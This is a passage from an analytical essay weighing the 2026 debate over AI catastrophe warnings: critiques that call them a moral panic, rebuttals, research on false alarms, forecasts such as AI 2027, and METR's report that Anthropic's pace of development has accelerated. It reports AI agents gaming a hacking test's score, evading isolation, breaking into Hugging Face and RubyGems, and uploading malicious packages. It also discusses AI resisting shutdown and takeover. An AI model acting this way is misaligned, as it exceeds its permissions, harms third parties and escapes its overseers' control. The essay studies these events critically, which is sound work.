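Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) make an academic version of this charge in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*. They start from the sociologist Stanley Cohen's account of a moral panic, in which a minor incident attracts exaggerated coverage, public figures condemn some group as a threat to society's values, experts propose remedies, and the resulting controls outlast the fear. The targets, whom Cohen called "folk devils", are usually people with little power.

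Luccioni and LaCroix think the panic over AI inverts this pattern, because company leaders and investors spread the fear themselves, and the folk devil is an imaginary, superhuman version of their own product. In their view, claiming that a technology could destroy civilisation "implicitly certifies its immense power" and its market value. They also argue that fear of catastrophe can support licensing schemes and expensive compliance procedures that favour established labs, though they add that this depends on how legislators design them. SB 53's exemption shows why that condition matters.

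They add that describing AI as an autonomous force can shift blame away from the company that built it, a further benefit that other critics tend to miss. After the Hugging Face attack, they argue, talk of "rogue" agents recast OpenAI's security failures as the unpredictable behavior of a machine. This objection can hold even if the danger is real. A chemical company whose tank explodes cannot excuse itself by saying that chemicals are volatile, and the same should apply to a lab whose agents escape.

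The rest of their account is harder to test. They cite headlines and interpret the companies' interests, but offer no evidence of what executives intended. They also argue that protesters and well-meaning critics amplify the hype by treating AI as a single menacing thing. If opponents can serve the companies' interests by accident, so can a frightened executive, and a warning that helps a company wasn't necessarily designed to. Calling the fear a moral panic assumes that it is out of proportion to the danger, and researchers disagree about whether it is.

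Their claim that company leaders are the main source of warnings about catastrophe is also hard to reconcile with the history of those warnings. Eliezer Yudkowsky was writing about the danger years before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and he wants governments to prohibit what both companies are trying to build.

### Scott Alexander's rebuttal

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, calls all these stories "clearly false", arguing that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the executives were worried before they had companies, and that the alleged plots would be "incredibly dumb". He is a participant in the dispute. He and Daniel Kokotajlo, along with others, wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI may destroy humanity.

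He first cites a survey of outside experts by AI Impacts, in which about half of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or permanent disempowerment. He says most of them were academics with no company affiliation. He also cites Hinton, Bengio, and people who left the labs, such as Kokotajlo and Coxon. He points out that LeCun, by contrast, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried.

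This is strong evidence that people can come to fear AI without owning a lab. It does not show that outsiders are "just as concerned" as insiders, because the survey figure Alexander cites does not compare the two groups. Several of his outsiders also have ties to the industry. Hinton worked for Google until he began to warn the public, and Paul Christiano, whom Alexander lists among the people who left, now sits on OpenAI's board. AI safety nonprofits also receive major donations from Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large investment round. These ties give critics reason to scrutinize the nonprofits, but they can't explain the answers of hundreds of academics in an anonymous survey.

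Alexander's second argument is that Amodei was concerned about AI risk long before he co-founded Anthropic. In October 2013 Amodei took part in a recorded discussion with Yudkowsky and others about how to reduce the risk from superintelligence. He was not working in technology at the time, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In a 2017 podcast, when he worked at OpenAI, he worried about an "arms race" in which safety would slip, and hoped that the competing organisations could learn to cooperate, which is close to what he proposed in September 2026.

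Alexander also cites a New Yorker account of OpenAI in 2017. Amodei hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested that the labs form a coalition and eventually work with an international body modelled on NATO. Hedley recalled that Brockman kept asking how the idea would help them raise more money and win. If the account is accurate, Brockman was thinking about the business and did not see Amodei's worries as helping it.

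The early record makes it very unlikely that Amodei invented his fears to sell Claude. But it can't show why he voices them at a particular moment, or why he prefers some remedies to others. A person can hold a belief for years and then express it more loudly when that becomes useful. The argument is also weaker for Altman. In early 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, he described superhuman machine intelligence as perhaps the greatest threat to humanity's survival. But in April 2026 he mocked a competitor's fear-based marketing, and in September he endorsed a call by that company's chief executive to slow down.

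Alexander overstates his case on whether the plot would be profitable. Its drawbacks are easy to find. Anthropic's warnings and its support for regulation drew public attacks from the White House. Amodei has also said the company gave up significant short-term revenue by refusing to sell to firms under Chinese control. An executive interested only in money could more easily have promised that the product was safe, as sellers of other goods generally do.

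But customers kept buying from Anthropic while Amodei and Clark were warning about the technology. Amodei reported that the company's annual revenue rate grew from $1 billion to $7 billion over nine months in 2025. That growth probably had more to do with the quality of its models than with its founders' warnings. A reputation for caution may still help to win business from banks and governments, and it has certainly helped to recruit researchers, including Coxon. Frightening people could therefore be a poor strategy for the industry but a tolerable one for the company that looks most careful.

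Alexander's first two arguments refute the idea that companies made up the danger. They don't rule out that executives believe in the danger, profit from saying so, and choose the warnings and remedies that suit them best, perhaps without noticing. A doctor who owns a vaccine company may be right about a disease and still recommend too many doses. Patients would be foolish to ignore the doctor or to let the doctor alone set the dose.

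### Who pays for the attacks on safety advocates

Supporters of regulation have made a similar charge against its opponents. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, claims that industry insiders and political groups drove much of the hostility that followed Coxon's resignation. He used AI tools to search Twitter for keywords, collect more than 10,000 posts, identify dozens of accounts, and sort their posts into nine lines of attack. Some posts called effective altruism, a movement that has funded much AI safety work, a "doomer cult". Others linked AI safety to the "woke left" or criticised METR. Posts in all nine categories spiked immediately after Coxon resigned.

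Johnston traces much of the activity to accounts connected to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the *All-In* podcast (which Sacks co-hosts) and political groups such as Leading the Future. Andreessen Horowitz pays for some of this political work. The White House reposted a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Trump described fears of AI taking over the world as "a HOAX".

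He shows convincingly that people with a financial or political interest in light regulation were attacking supporters of regulation. He is less convincing on coordination, because critics acting independently could also be expected to post suddenly more after such a widely read resignation. He searched for accounts that promoted the attacks, so his sample can't show what share of all criticism came from the industry. One of his nine categories, the argument that existing liability laws could replace new regulation, is an ordinary policy position that someone could hold without being paid. He acknowledges that several prominent critics have no known ties to the industry, and that a few on the left dismiss safety fears as hype.

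Johnston is an advocate too. He founded the Midas Project, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter scrutiny of AI companies, and his article appeared in Model Republic, a newsletter that sides with the safety groups in this dispute. He concedes that many well-funded organisations are trying to spread warnings about AI and deserve scepticism, but he complains that the other side has received less of it.

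Some of the money behind reassurances about AI comes from people at labs that warn about it, as well as from investors. OpenAI's Brockman is one of the largest donors to Leading the Future, although Altman, who runs the company, endorsed a slowdown. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to a political group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Huang's denials deserve the same scrutiny as Amodei's warnings, because Nvidia would sell fewer chips if the labs slowed down.

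Outsiders can check only some of these payments. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a type of American political committee that can spend without limit but must disclose its donors. Johnston describes Alliance for the Future, another group in his analysis, as a dark-money organisation, meaning that its funders are hidden from the public. Bank records or internal messages could show whether such groups paid for particular posts, but Johnston has published neither.

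## Failed predictions, false alarms and later events

Listeners can check a speaker's record as well as their financial interests and motives, which can't settle whether a warning is right. Sceptics often argue that people have predicted disaster from AI before and nothing happened. How much this counts against a new warning depends mainly on how confident the earlier speakers were and whether the dates they gave have passed.

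### What false alarms do to trust

In experiments he described in *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz told volunteers to expect an electric shock and then cancelled it. When he threatened them again, they showed less fear. Researchers who study real warnings have found a weaker and less consistent effect.

About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and reported in 2009 that more people died in places with a higher rate of recent false alarms. When that rate was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher. Simmons and Sutter inferred that people had become less willing to take shelter, though they had no data on how people responded to warnings.

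JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States for a 2019 study. A county's actual rate of false alarms did not predict whether its residents said they took protective action. Residents' guesses about the rate were unrelated to the true figure, and they generally thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. People may overstate how prudently they behave, so the survey does not refute Simmons and Sutter. But a bad record seems unlikely to destroy trust among people who don't know about it.

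People's beliefs about the record may matter more. Joseph Ripberger and colleagues found in 2015 that people who thought false alarms were common trusted the National Weather Service less, and that people with less trust were less inclined to respond to a warning. If the same is true of AI, the reputation of those who warn about it depends partly on which old predictions their critics keep repeating.

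Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn tested a possible remedy, also in 2015. Participants repeatedly decided whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a computer program that sometimes recommended salt when no frost followed. Slightly reducing false alarms did not significantly change how often people followed the advice. When participants also saw the probability of frost, they followed the advice more often and made better decisions. A speaker who gives the probability of a disaster may therefore keep more trust if it does not happen than one who simply predicts it.

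Weather forecasters have an advantage over AI researchers because they issue thousands of warnings, the outcomes are known within hours, and everyone accepts that tornadoes exist. A listener who doubts that AI could ever cause a catastrophe may treat one failed prediction as confirmation of that doubt.

### What a quiet record can show

A forecaster who gives a danger a 10% chance expects it not to occur nine times in ten. If ten people warn of ten unrelated dangers, each with a 10% chance, the chance that none occurs is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Critics could then list ten failed warnings even though every forecaster had given the right odds. If the correct odds had been 90% for each danger, the chance that none occurred would be one in ten billion.

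The rule for judging sincerity also works for judging accuracy. Suppose a listener sees a 50% chance that a forecaster's estimates are right and a 50% chance that the dangers are imaginary. If the forecaster gave each danger a 10% chance, the listener's confidence in the estimates should fall to 47% after one danger fails to occur and to 26% after ten. If the forecaster gave each a 90% chance, it should fall to 9% after one.

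Predicting something with certainty puts a speaker's reputation at risk. In 1960 the novelist and physicist C. P. Snow said it was certain that some nuclear weapons would go off within ten years through accident, folly or madness. None did. That outcome counts heavily against his forecast, but it would count much less against a forecast that put the chance at 10%.

Most warnings about AI catastrophe give probabilities nearer to 10% than to 90%, and few have passed their deadlines. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% covers a decade, which is roughly 1% a year if the risk is spread evenly, so one year without a catastrophe is little evidence against it. The 2023 pause letter gave neither a probability nor a date. Labs have since trained far stronger systems without a catastrophe, but this does not clearly refute the letter, and a later disaster would not do much to confirm it. The warnings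 also overlap. If ten researchers predict the same event and it does not happen, there is only one outcome to learn from.

Sceptics are right that every past warning of human extinction has failed or remains open. But survivors would see that record however large the danger had been, because extinction would have left nobody to observe it. Smaller accidents are more informative. If AI systems able to overpower people would probably cause smaller accidents first, a series of them is evidence for the danger and a long period without any is evidence against it.

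### When precaution pays

A precaution can be worthwhile even if the alarm usually proves false. The rule is to act when the following holds:

Probability of the harm × loss that acting would avoid > cost of acting

Suppose salting a town's roads costs $10,000 and prevents $100,000 of damage if frost comes. The town should salt whenever the chance of frost is above 10%. If forecasters put it at 20% every night for a month, the town should salt every night, even though it will waste the salt on about four nights in five.

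A company deciding whether to delay a new model can reason the same way. If the delay costs $1 billion and lowers the chance of a $100 billion cyberattack from 10% to 5%, it prevents an expected loss of $5 billion. The attack probably would not have happened anyway, so critics may later call the delay needless. But if a competitor will release an equally dangerous model next month, the delay may prevent almost none of the expected loss, however serious the danger is.

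This rule is hard to apply to extinction. If the loss is unlimited, any probability above zero justifies any measure to prevent it, so a one-in-a-trillion chance would justify shutting down every computer in the world. But an equally small chance that AI would save humanity from an asteroid would justify building AI as fast as possible, so the rule doesn't help in choosing between the two.

People who favour precaution can avoid this result by treating the loss as very large but finite, and by counting any dangers that the precaution itself creates. They can also refuse to act on probabilities unsupported by evidence. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% can justify an expensive response without assuming an unlimited loss, so a critic would do better to dispute the 10%.

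### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs. The company published a small version but withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was unsure whether this was the right choice. Journalists simplified this to a claim that the AI was too dangerous to release.

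OpenAI published larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August 2019. Also in August, two graduate students at Brown University released their own copy of the full model, so withholding it could have delayed its spread by only a few months. OpenAI released the original in November and reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

Critics still cite OpenAI's delayed release of GPT-2 as a false alarm. But OpenAI had said only that misuse was possible and that waiting was prudent, not that a catastrophe was coming. The nine-month delay also had little downside, since no commercial product depended on the model. The episode was an obvious precedent for Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos in 2026, because Jack Clark and Dario Amodei had held senior posts at OpenAI in 2019.

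The apparent lack of misuse after GPT-2's release does not show whether delaying the release was useful. The delay may have prevented some misuse, or GPT-2 may have written too poorly to be worth misusing. People later used stronger models for spam and phishing, which suggests that OpenAI identified the right kinds of misuse but worried about them too early.

### "AI 2027" and its authors' grades

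Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published a much more detailed forecast, *AI 2027*, on 3 April 2025. They said they were aiming for predictive accuracy and were not recommending a course of action. The forecast tells the story of a fictional AI company and its Chinese rival, and has two endings, a "race" in which AI wipes out humanity and a more hopeful "slowdown".

*Introducing AI 2027*, a post by Alexander on the blog Astral Codex Ten, summarises the scenario's timetable. AI agents improve gradually in 2025 and 2026, and in 2027 they become good enough at coding to speed up AI research substantially. An intelligence explosion passes human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028.

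Many readers took the title of "AI 2027" to mean that superintelligence would arrive in 2027. In November 2025 the forecasters added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year, and that their medians were somewhat later. Someone who gives 2027 a 20% chance, and every other year less, still thinks it 80% likely that superintelligence won't arrive in 2027. But the forecasters chose the title, so they share the blame for the misunderstanding.

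Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster rests partly on a post he wrote in 2021 about the years up to 2026. Alexander, who was promoting their joint project, judged it almost entirely right, with three exceptions. American restrictions on chip exports to China and AI's first victory over people at the board game Diplomacy both came earlier than Kokotajlo had predicted, and the rise in AI-generated propaganda that he expected did not happen. This is an impressive record for a post written before ChatGPT, but people notice a forecaster after a success, and many others made predictions that have been forgotten.

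In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025. It found that progress on the quantities it could measure had been very roughly 65% as fast as its scenario predicted, and that most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that rate, the intelligence explosion the scenario placed in mid-2027 would come in autumn 2028. A group that publishes such a grade is easier to trust than one that ignores its old forecasts, though outsiders might have chosen different quantities to measure.

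The forecasters also kept changing their dates. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reports the first of these revisions.

| When | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 the most likely year, medians somewhat later |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo: "around 2030"; the group's model: superintelligence in 2034 |
| November 2026 | Kokotajlo: an intelligence explosion "in 2027 after all" |

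Changing a forecast in response to evidence is sensible, and the group announced each change. But its dates moved by several years in both directions within about a year, which shows how little anyone should rely on a single date. Gary Marcus had called the scenario "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". By late 2026, events had resembled the scenario's early chapters but unfolded more slowly. The catastrophe it described was still in the future, so that part could not yet be assessed.

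### The claim that nothing had happened yet

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 30 November 2025) argued that warnings of extinction from AI depend on three things that nobody had observed: AI that keeps improving itself, AI with "autonomous strategic awareness", and lethal misalignment that engineers cannot correct. El Louadi wrote that their continued absence, sixty years after the mathematician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion, should make people more sceptical.

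He was right that nobody had seen a machine improve itself without people directing the work. Human researchers had also devised every major advance in model design from 2023 to 2025. But most of the sixty years provide little evidence, because until recently no machine could have contributed to AI research.

Two of El Louadi's graphs are weaker evidence than they look. One shows smooth progress with no sign of acceleration, but it plots expected performance, which he calculated from the growth in computing power, rather than measured results. His formula assumes a smooth relationship between the two, so the line would have been smooth however the models performed. In the other, annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fall from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rises nearly fivefold, but gains must shrink as scores approach the test's maximum of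 100%.

### The attack on Hugging Face

An attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, ran from 11 to 13 July 2026. The company disclosed on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. Four days later, OpenAI concluded that the attackers were likely its own AI agents, which had been taking part in a test of hacking ability.

METR investigated and published its findings on 26 August. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

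The break-in strongly supports the warning that AI agents will pursue a score by means their developers never approved. Clark's video-game boat did the same in 2016, but it could only go round in circles, while these agents broke into a real company. The break-in also supports the warning that labs may lose track of their own systems, since OpenAI identified the agents responsible only after the victim had gone public. El Louadi's argument that models were too deferential to people does not fit agents that organise an unauthorised attack, although the same model can flatter a user in one setting and break rules in another.

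The incident gives much less support to the claim that AI will try to kill or permanently overpower people. The agents were seeking information about a test, nobody died, and OpenAI contained them once it knew. Any broader conclusion requires extrapolating from one case in which the stakes were low. Someone who expects early failures to be survivable and instructive can fairly cite the attack as an example, but a worried researcher can answer that a more capable group of agents with an equally trivial aim might be harder to stop.

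### METR's report on Anthropic's pace

METR's researchers were already at Anthropic when Amodei called for slower development in September. Their estimate that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before became the most influential new evidence in the dispute. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the researchers held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers. METR took no payment from Anthropic but received free use of its models.

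The estimate is based mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. The researchers compared the index's growth since October 2025 with its earlier growth. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports the figure Anthropic published alongside its model Haiku 5.5, before METR included newer unreleased models.

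| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |
| Anthropic's models on its own index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, under other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's figure with Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |

METR offered two explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its competitors' are. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Some acceleration is likely, but "twice as fast" is the middle of a wide range.

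METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees using the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence.

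Individuals can gain much more from AI than their company does. Suppose 45% of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments, which AI cannot shorten, and AI does the remaining work 12 times faster. The whole project then goes only about twice as fast.

METR also looked for bottlenecks that would stop progress over the next 12 months, such as shortages of data or computing power, and found no significant ones. It changed its mind several times during the investigation and was not confident in the result. People still directed the research, so the speed-up is not the self-sustaining improvement that El Louadi said nobody had observed, but his claim that there was no sign of acceleration no longer holds.

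#### The redactions

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) before publication. The assessment discloses that the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. METR could disclose this and say which conclusions depended on the missing material.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. His argument is coherent, but a company protecting its lead before a stock market listing would also make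 it. Showing the full text to a government body under a duty of confidentiality would meet both his concerns.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), the Substack writer Zvi Mowshowitz says he wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full report. He also reads METR as implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published figures. That may be so, but METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to read it. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also mentions some disagreement within METR's team.

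Outsiders must therefore rely on METR's judgement. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes the finding somewhat more credible. But METR's closeness to the company counts against it. Mother Jones reports that a co-author received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR disclosed this and has since begun requiring recusal in such cases.

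#### What METR said about danger

METR assessed the pace of AI development separately from the immediate danger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra thought the evidence showed that Anthropic had by then crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

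METR added that the public version of Anthropic's August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's statement is better evidence for part of Jacob Coxon's complaint than anything he published, because METR could compare the company's public account with its private data. But it concerns the speed of research and does not show that executives were hiding a belief in imminent extinction.

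### The forecasts of November 2026

Several researchers brought their forecasts forward after METR published. Paul Christiano saw "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that some experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's automation figures that its research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2027.

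In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) distinguishes three events: the arrival of an AI that can take over AI research, the point at which people can no longer change course, and the death of everyone. He put the first at somewhat under 50% for 2027 and called the second realistic but unlikely in that year. A headline that merges these events would misreport a forecast about AI research as a predicted date for human extinction. Although Mowshowitz is among the more alarmed commentators, he worried that some people were overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the normal expectation.

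Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research and as moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion will follow. An explosion requires the feedback loop between better AI and faster research to be strong enough to keep accelerating even if the supply of computing power stays fixed. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress might slow down even with AI doing all the research. A doubling of speed over one year can't show whether progress will keep accelerating or slow down.

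Sceptics also had new data. Later in November OpenAI published research on its own models, with more detail than Anthropic had allowed METR to release. Mother Jones reports that, on a measure similar to METR's main one, OpenAI found only a small increase in its rate of progress. Its staff still valued the help from AI, and many used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of AI resources a day.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares AI forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. Forecasters often measure AI by how long a person would need to do the tasks it can complete. Naam argues that the test tasks are tidier than real work because a computer must be able to grade them. From June to October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's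 chart had implied.

His objection is strong against anyone who treats a test score as a measure of useful work. It is less decisive against the latest warnings, because he uses little or no data from Anthropic, the company METR studied, and five months is a short period. The two companies may really differ, or METR's index may exaggerate Anthropic's acceleration, as the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers would suggest. Only Anthropic can release the evidence that would help decide between these explanations.

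Informed opponents can disagree less than their language implies. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) introduces a conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a more sceptical researcher. Kokotajlo saw a more than 50% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI better than any human expert, and Erdil put the chance at around 20%. Both thought either figure was high enough to require a serious plan.

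Waiting will not clearly show which of them was right. Suppose a listener trusts the two men equally and takes Kokotajlo's figure to be 50%. If 2029 arrives without an explosion, the listener's confidence in Kokotajlo's estimate should fall only from 50% to 38%.

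## The charge of complacency, and the appeal to other dangers

Kokotajlo and Erdil both wanted a plan for an intelligence explosion, and people who see no need for one are accused of complacency. Their accusers have to explain why so many well-informed people are calm, and usually say that calm people fear looking foolish, rely on bad arguments, or have money or status to lose. Many opponents of a slowdown instead fear that a competitor or China will win, and they think the other side is complacent about that.

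### Yudkowsky's missing fire alarm

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) starts with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They asked students to complete a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Of eight groups of three, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. Each student tried to look calm while checking how the others reacted, and took their calm as a sign that nothing was wrong.

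A fire alarm solves this problem because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. It does not have to be accurate. Yudkowsky could not recall an alarm that had signaled a real fire, and he thinks smoke under a door is better evidence. He argued that nothing would ever do the same for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work, because people could explain away every impressive result. For instance, when a computer beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, researchers mostly learned that a machine could win at chess without general intelligence.

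Yudkowsky also distrusted experts' sense of how far away AGI was. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew two years later. Yudkowsky argued that a machine seems about as distant two years before it arrives as fifty years before, if you can't see how to build it. At a conference where eminent researchers had agreed that AGI was very distant, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence he got two tentative answers. One was that programs would not reach 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. That prediction held for its two years, but by the end of 2019 a model was scoring about 90%.

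Yudkowsky's historical examples are all inventions that did arrive soon. Insiders have also expected inventions too early, as when the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. Yudkowsky accepts that people who said an invention was fifty years away were often right, but he argues that we can learn little from their confidence. That is a good reason not to take comfort from calm colleagues, but it is no reason to think that danger is near. Frightened people also copy one another. At a lab that hires people for their worry about AI, the employee afraid of looking foolish may be the one who thinks the warning signs are harmless.

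His most practical demand was that anyone who says it is too early to work on safety say what they will do later and what will prompt them to start. He thought that people without such a plan were just procrastinating.

The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* lists Altman, Musk, Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella among those who supported Amodei's call or indicated agreement in September 2026. Admitting fear had become much easier, so Yudkowsky seems to have been wrong to predict that it would never be socially safe. He was right that the evidence would remain open to dispute, since the American president called the warnings a hoax that same week.

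### Catalogues of bad arguments, and the word "denier"

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell sorts the reasons people give for not worrying about AI. He thinks some fail immediately, such as the argument that pocket calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. Others are that superhuman AI is impossible, that it is too soon to worry, that other problems matter more, or that people could simply switch the machine off. He answers the last by saying that a machine cannot achieve its goal once it is off, so a capable one would have a reason to stop people from switching it off.

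Russell answers the claim that it is too soon to worry about AI with an analogy that Yudkowsky borrows. If astronomers spotted an alien spaceship due to land in thirty years, people would start preparing at once. The analogy is persuasive to anyone who agrees that dangerous AI is already in sight, but many sceptics deny that. Russell's answer to Andrew Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars is better. He points out that nobody was trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies are spending heavily on making AI more capable. A fairer comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe.

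Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, quote that answer in a longer catalogue. They distinguish denial, which dismisses the danger altogether, from scepticism, which accepts some danger and doubts its extent. The distinction is useful, but they then sort both by the type of "mistaken thinking" involved, which leaves no place for a sceptic who is right. One of the people they answer is Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who put the chance of things going well by default at 90%. Evan Hubinger, whose critics call him an alarmist, puts the danger not much higher than the 10% this implies. Shah expects AI systems to fail in small ways before they fail in fatal ones, so that people can learn. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that this is not necessarily true, but that does not show it is unlikely.

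By 2026 journalists were also using the word "denier". In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) recommends two responses to the year's news: "Be afraid, and regulate aggressively." He lists the summer's incidents, which go well beyond Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed four cases of its agents hacking other companies, and Meta disclosed one. OpenAI admitted its agents had hacked a German wiki and RubyGems, a store of shared code. Researchers said the agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems, while OpenAI called their actions "benign".

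In arguments about climate change, a denier is someone who rejects measurements. The word fits a person who claims that the summer's break-ins never happened, but it fits badly for someone who doubts that AI will cause extinction, because that is a forecast. Futrelle compares the incidents to cockroaches, since seeing one usually means there are more. This is a reasonable inference about the number of incidents, and further disclosures did follow the first, but it does not show that the next incident will be bigger. Ajeya Cotra, whom he quotes, wrote that the Hugging Face attack felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. That would justify much more alarm, but her estimate depends on how hard the rest is, and nobody has seen an AI system attempt it.

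### The reasons calm people give

Someone can oppose a slowdown because they doubt that the danger is real, that it is near, or that slowing down would help. The word "complacent" does not distinguish between these positions.

Yann LeCun doubts all three. In June 2023 he told reporters in Paris that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, since nobody had invented either. He added that people would not build a system if they found it was unsafe. The comparison, like the phrase "an engineering problem", assumes that early failures will be survivable. His claim about unsafe systems assumes that developers who see a danger will stop, but Jacob Coxon complained that they see it and carry on.

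In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their argument on the difference between inventing a technology and putting it to use. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electricity, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy too. They take accidents, misuse and inequality seriously, and consider catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted developers, because this would concentrate power and fail badly once anyone got round the restrictions. They would rather strengthen defences that work no matter who has the technology.

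These proposals would take a lot of work, so the charge of complacency is unfair. Their weakness is that slow adoption offers little protection from a danger that begins inside a lab. The agents that broke into Hugging Face could do so without first being adopted by a hospital or a bank. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that ordinary security, properly applied, would have contained those agents.

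Jensen Huang of Nvidia thinks the risks are overblown. In Paris in June 2025, he argued that people develop technology safely by working in the open, as medical researchers do, rather than in secret and then declaring the result safe. Openness helps outsiders find faults, but it also gives a dangerous capability to everyone at once.

In 2017 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook called doomsday scenarios "pretty irresponsible", arguing that AI would prevent road deaths and improve medical diagnosis. Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited. Zuckerberg was right that delay can lead to deaths, and Musk did not address that point. But slowing the development of the most capable general systems need not delay driverless cars.

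David Sacks accepts for the sake of argument that the danger may be real. He wrote on 13 September that if a company's unreleased models are frightening enough, it should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He added that the labs had a selfish reason to be careful, because customers and victims could sue them over a damaging cyberattack. Liability does encourage care, but a company worth $1 trillion cannot pay for $10 trillion of damage. The threat of lawsuits therefore gives it too little reason to prevent the largest disasters, and no reason to prevent one that leaves nobody alive to sue.

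According to Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, Gary Marcus finds Coxon's account of the labs plausible and disputes only the timing of the danger. He signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, which shows that a person can reject the forecast and still want developers to slow down.

### Pinker and Alexander

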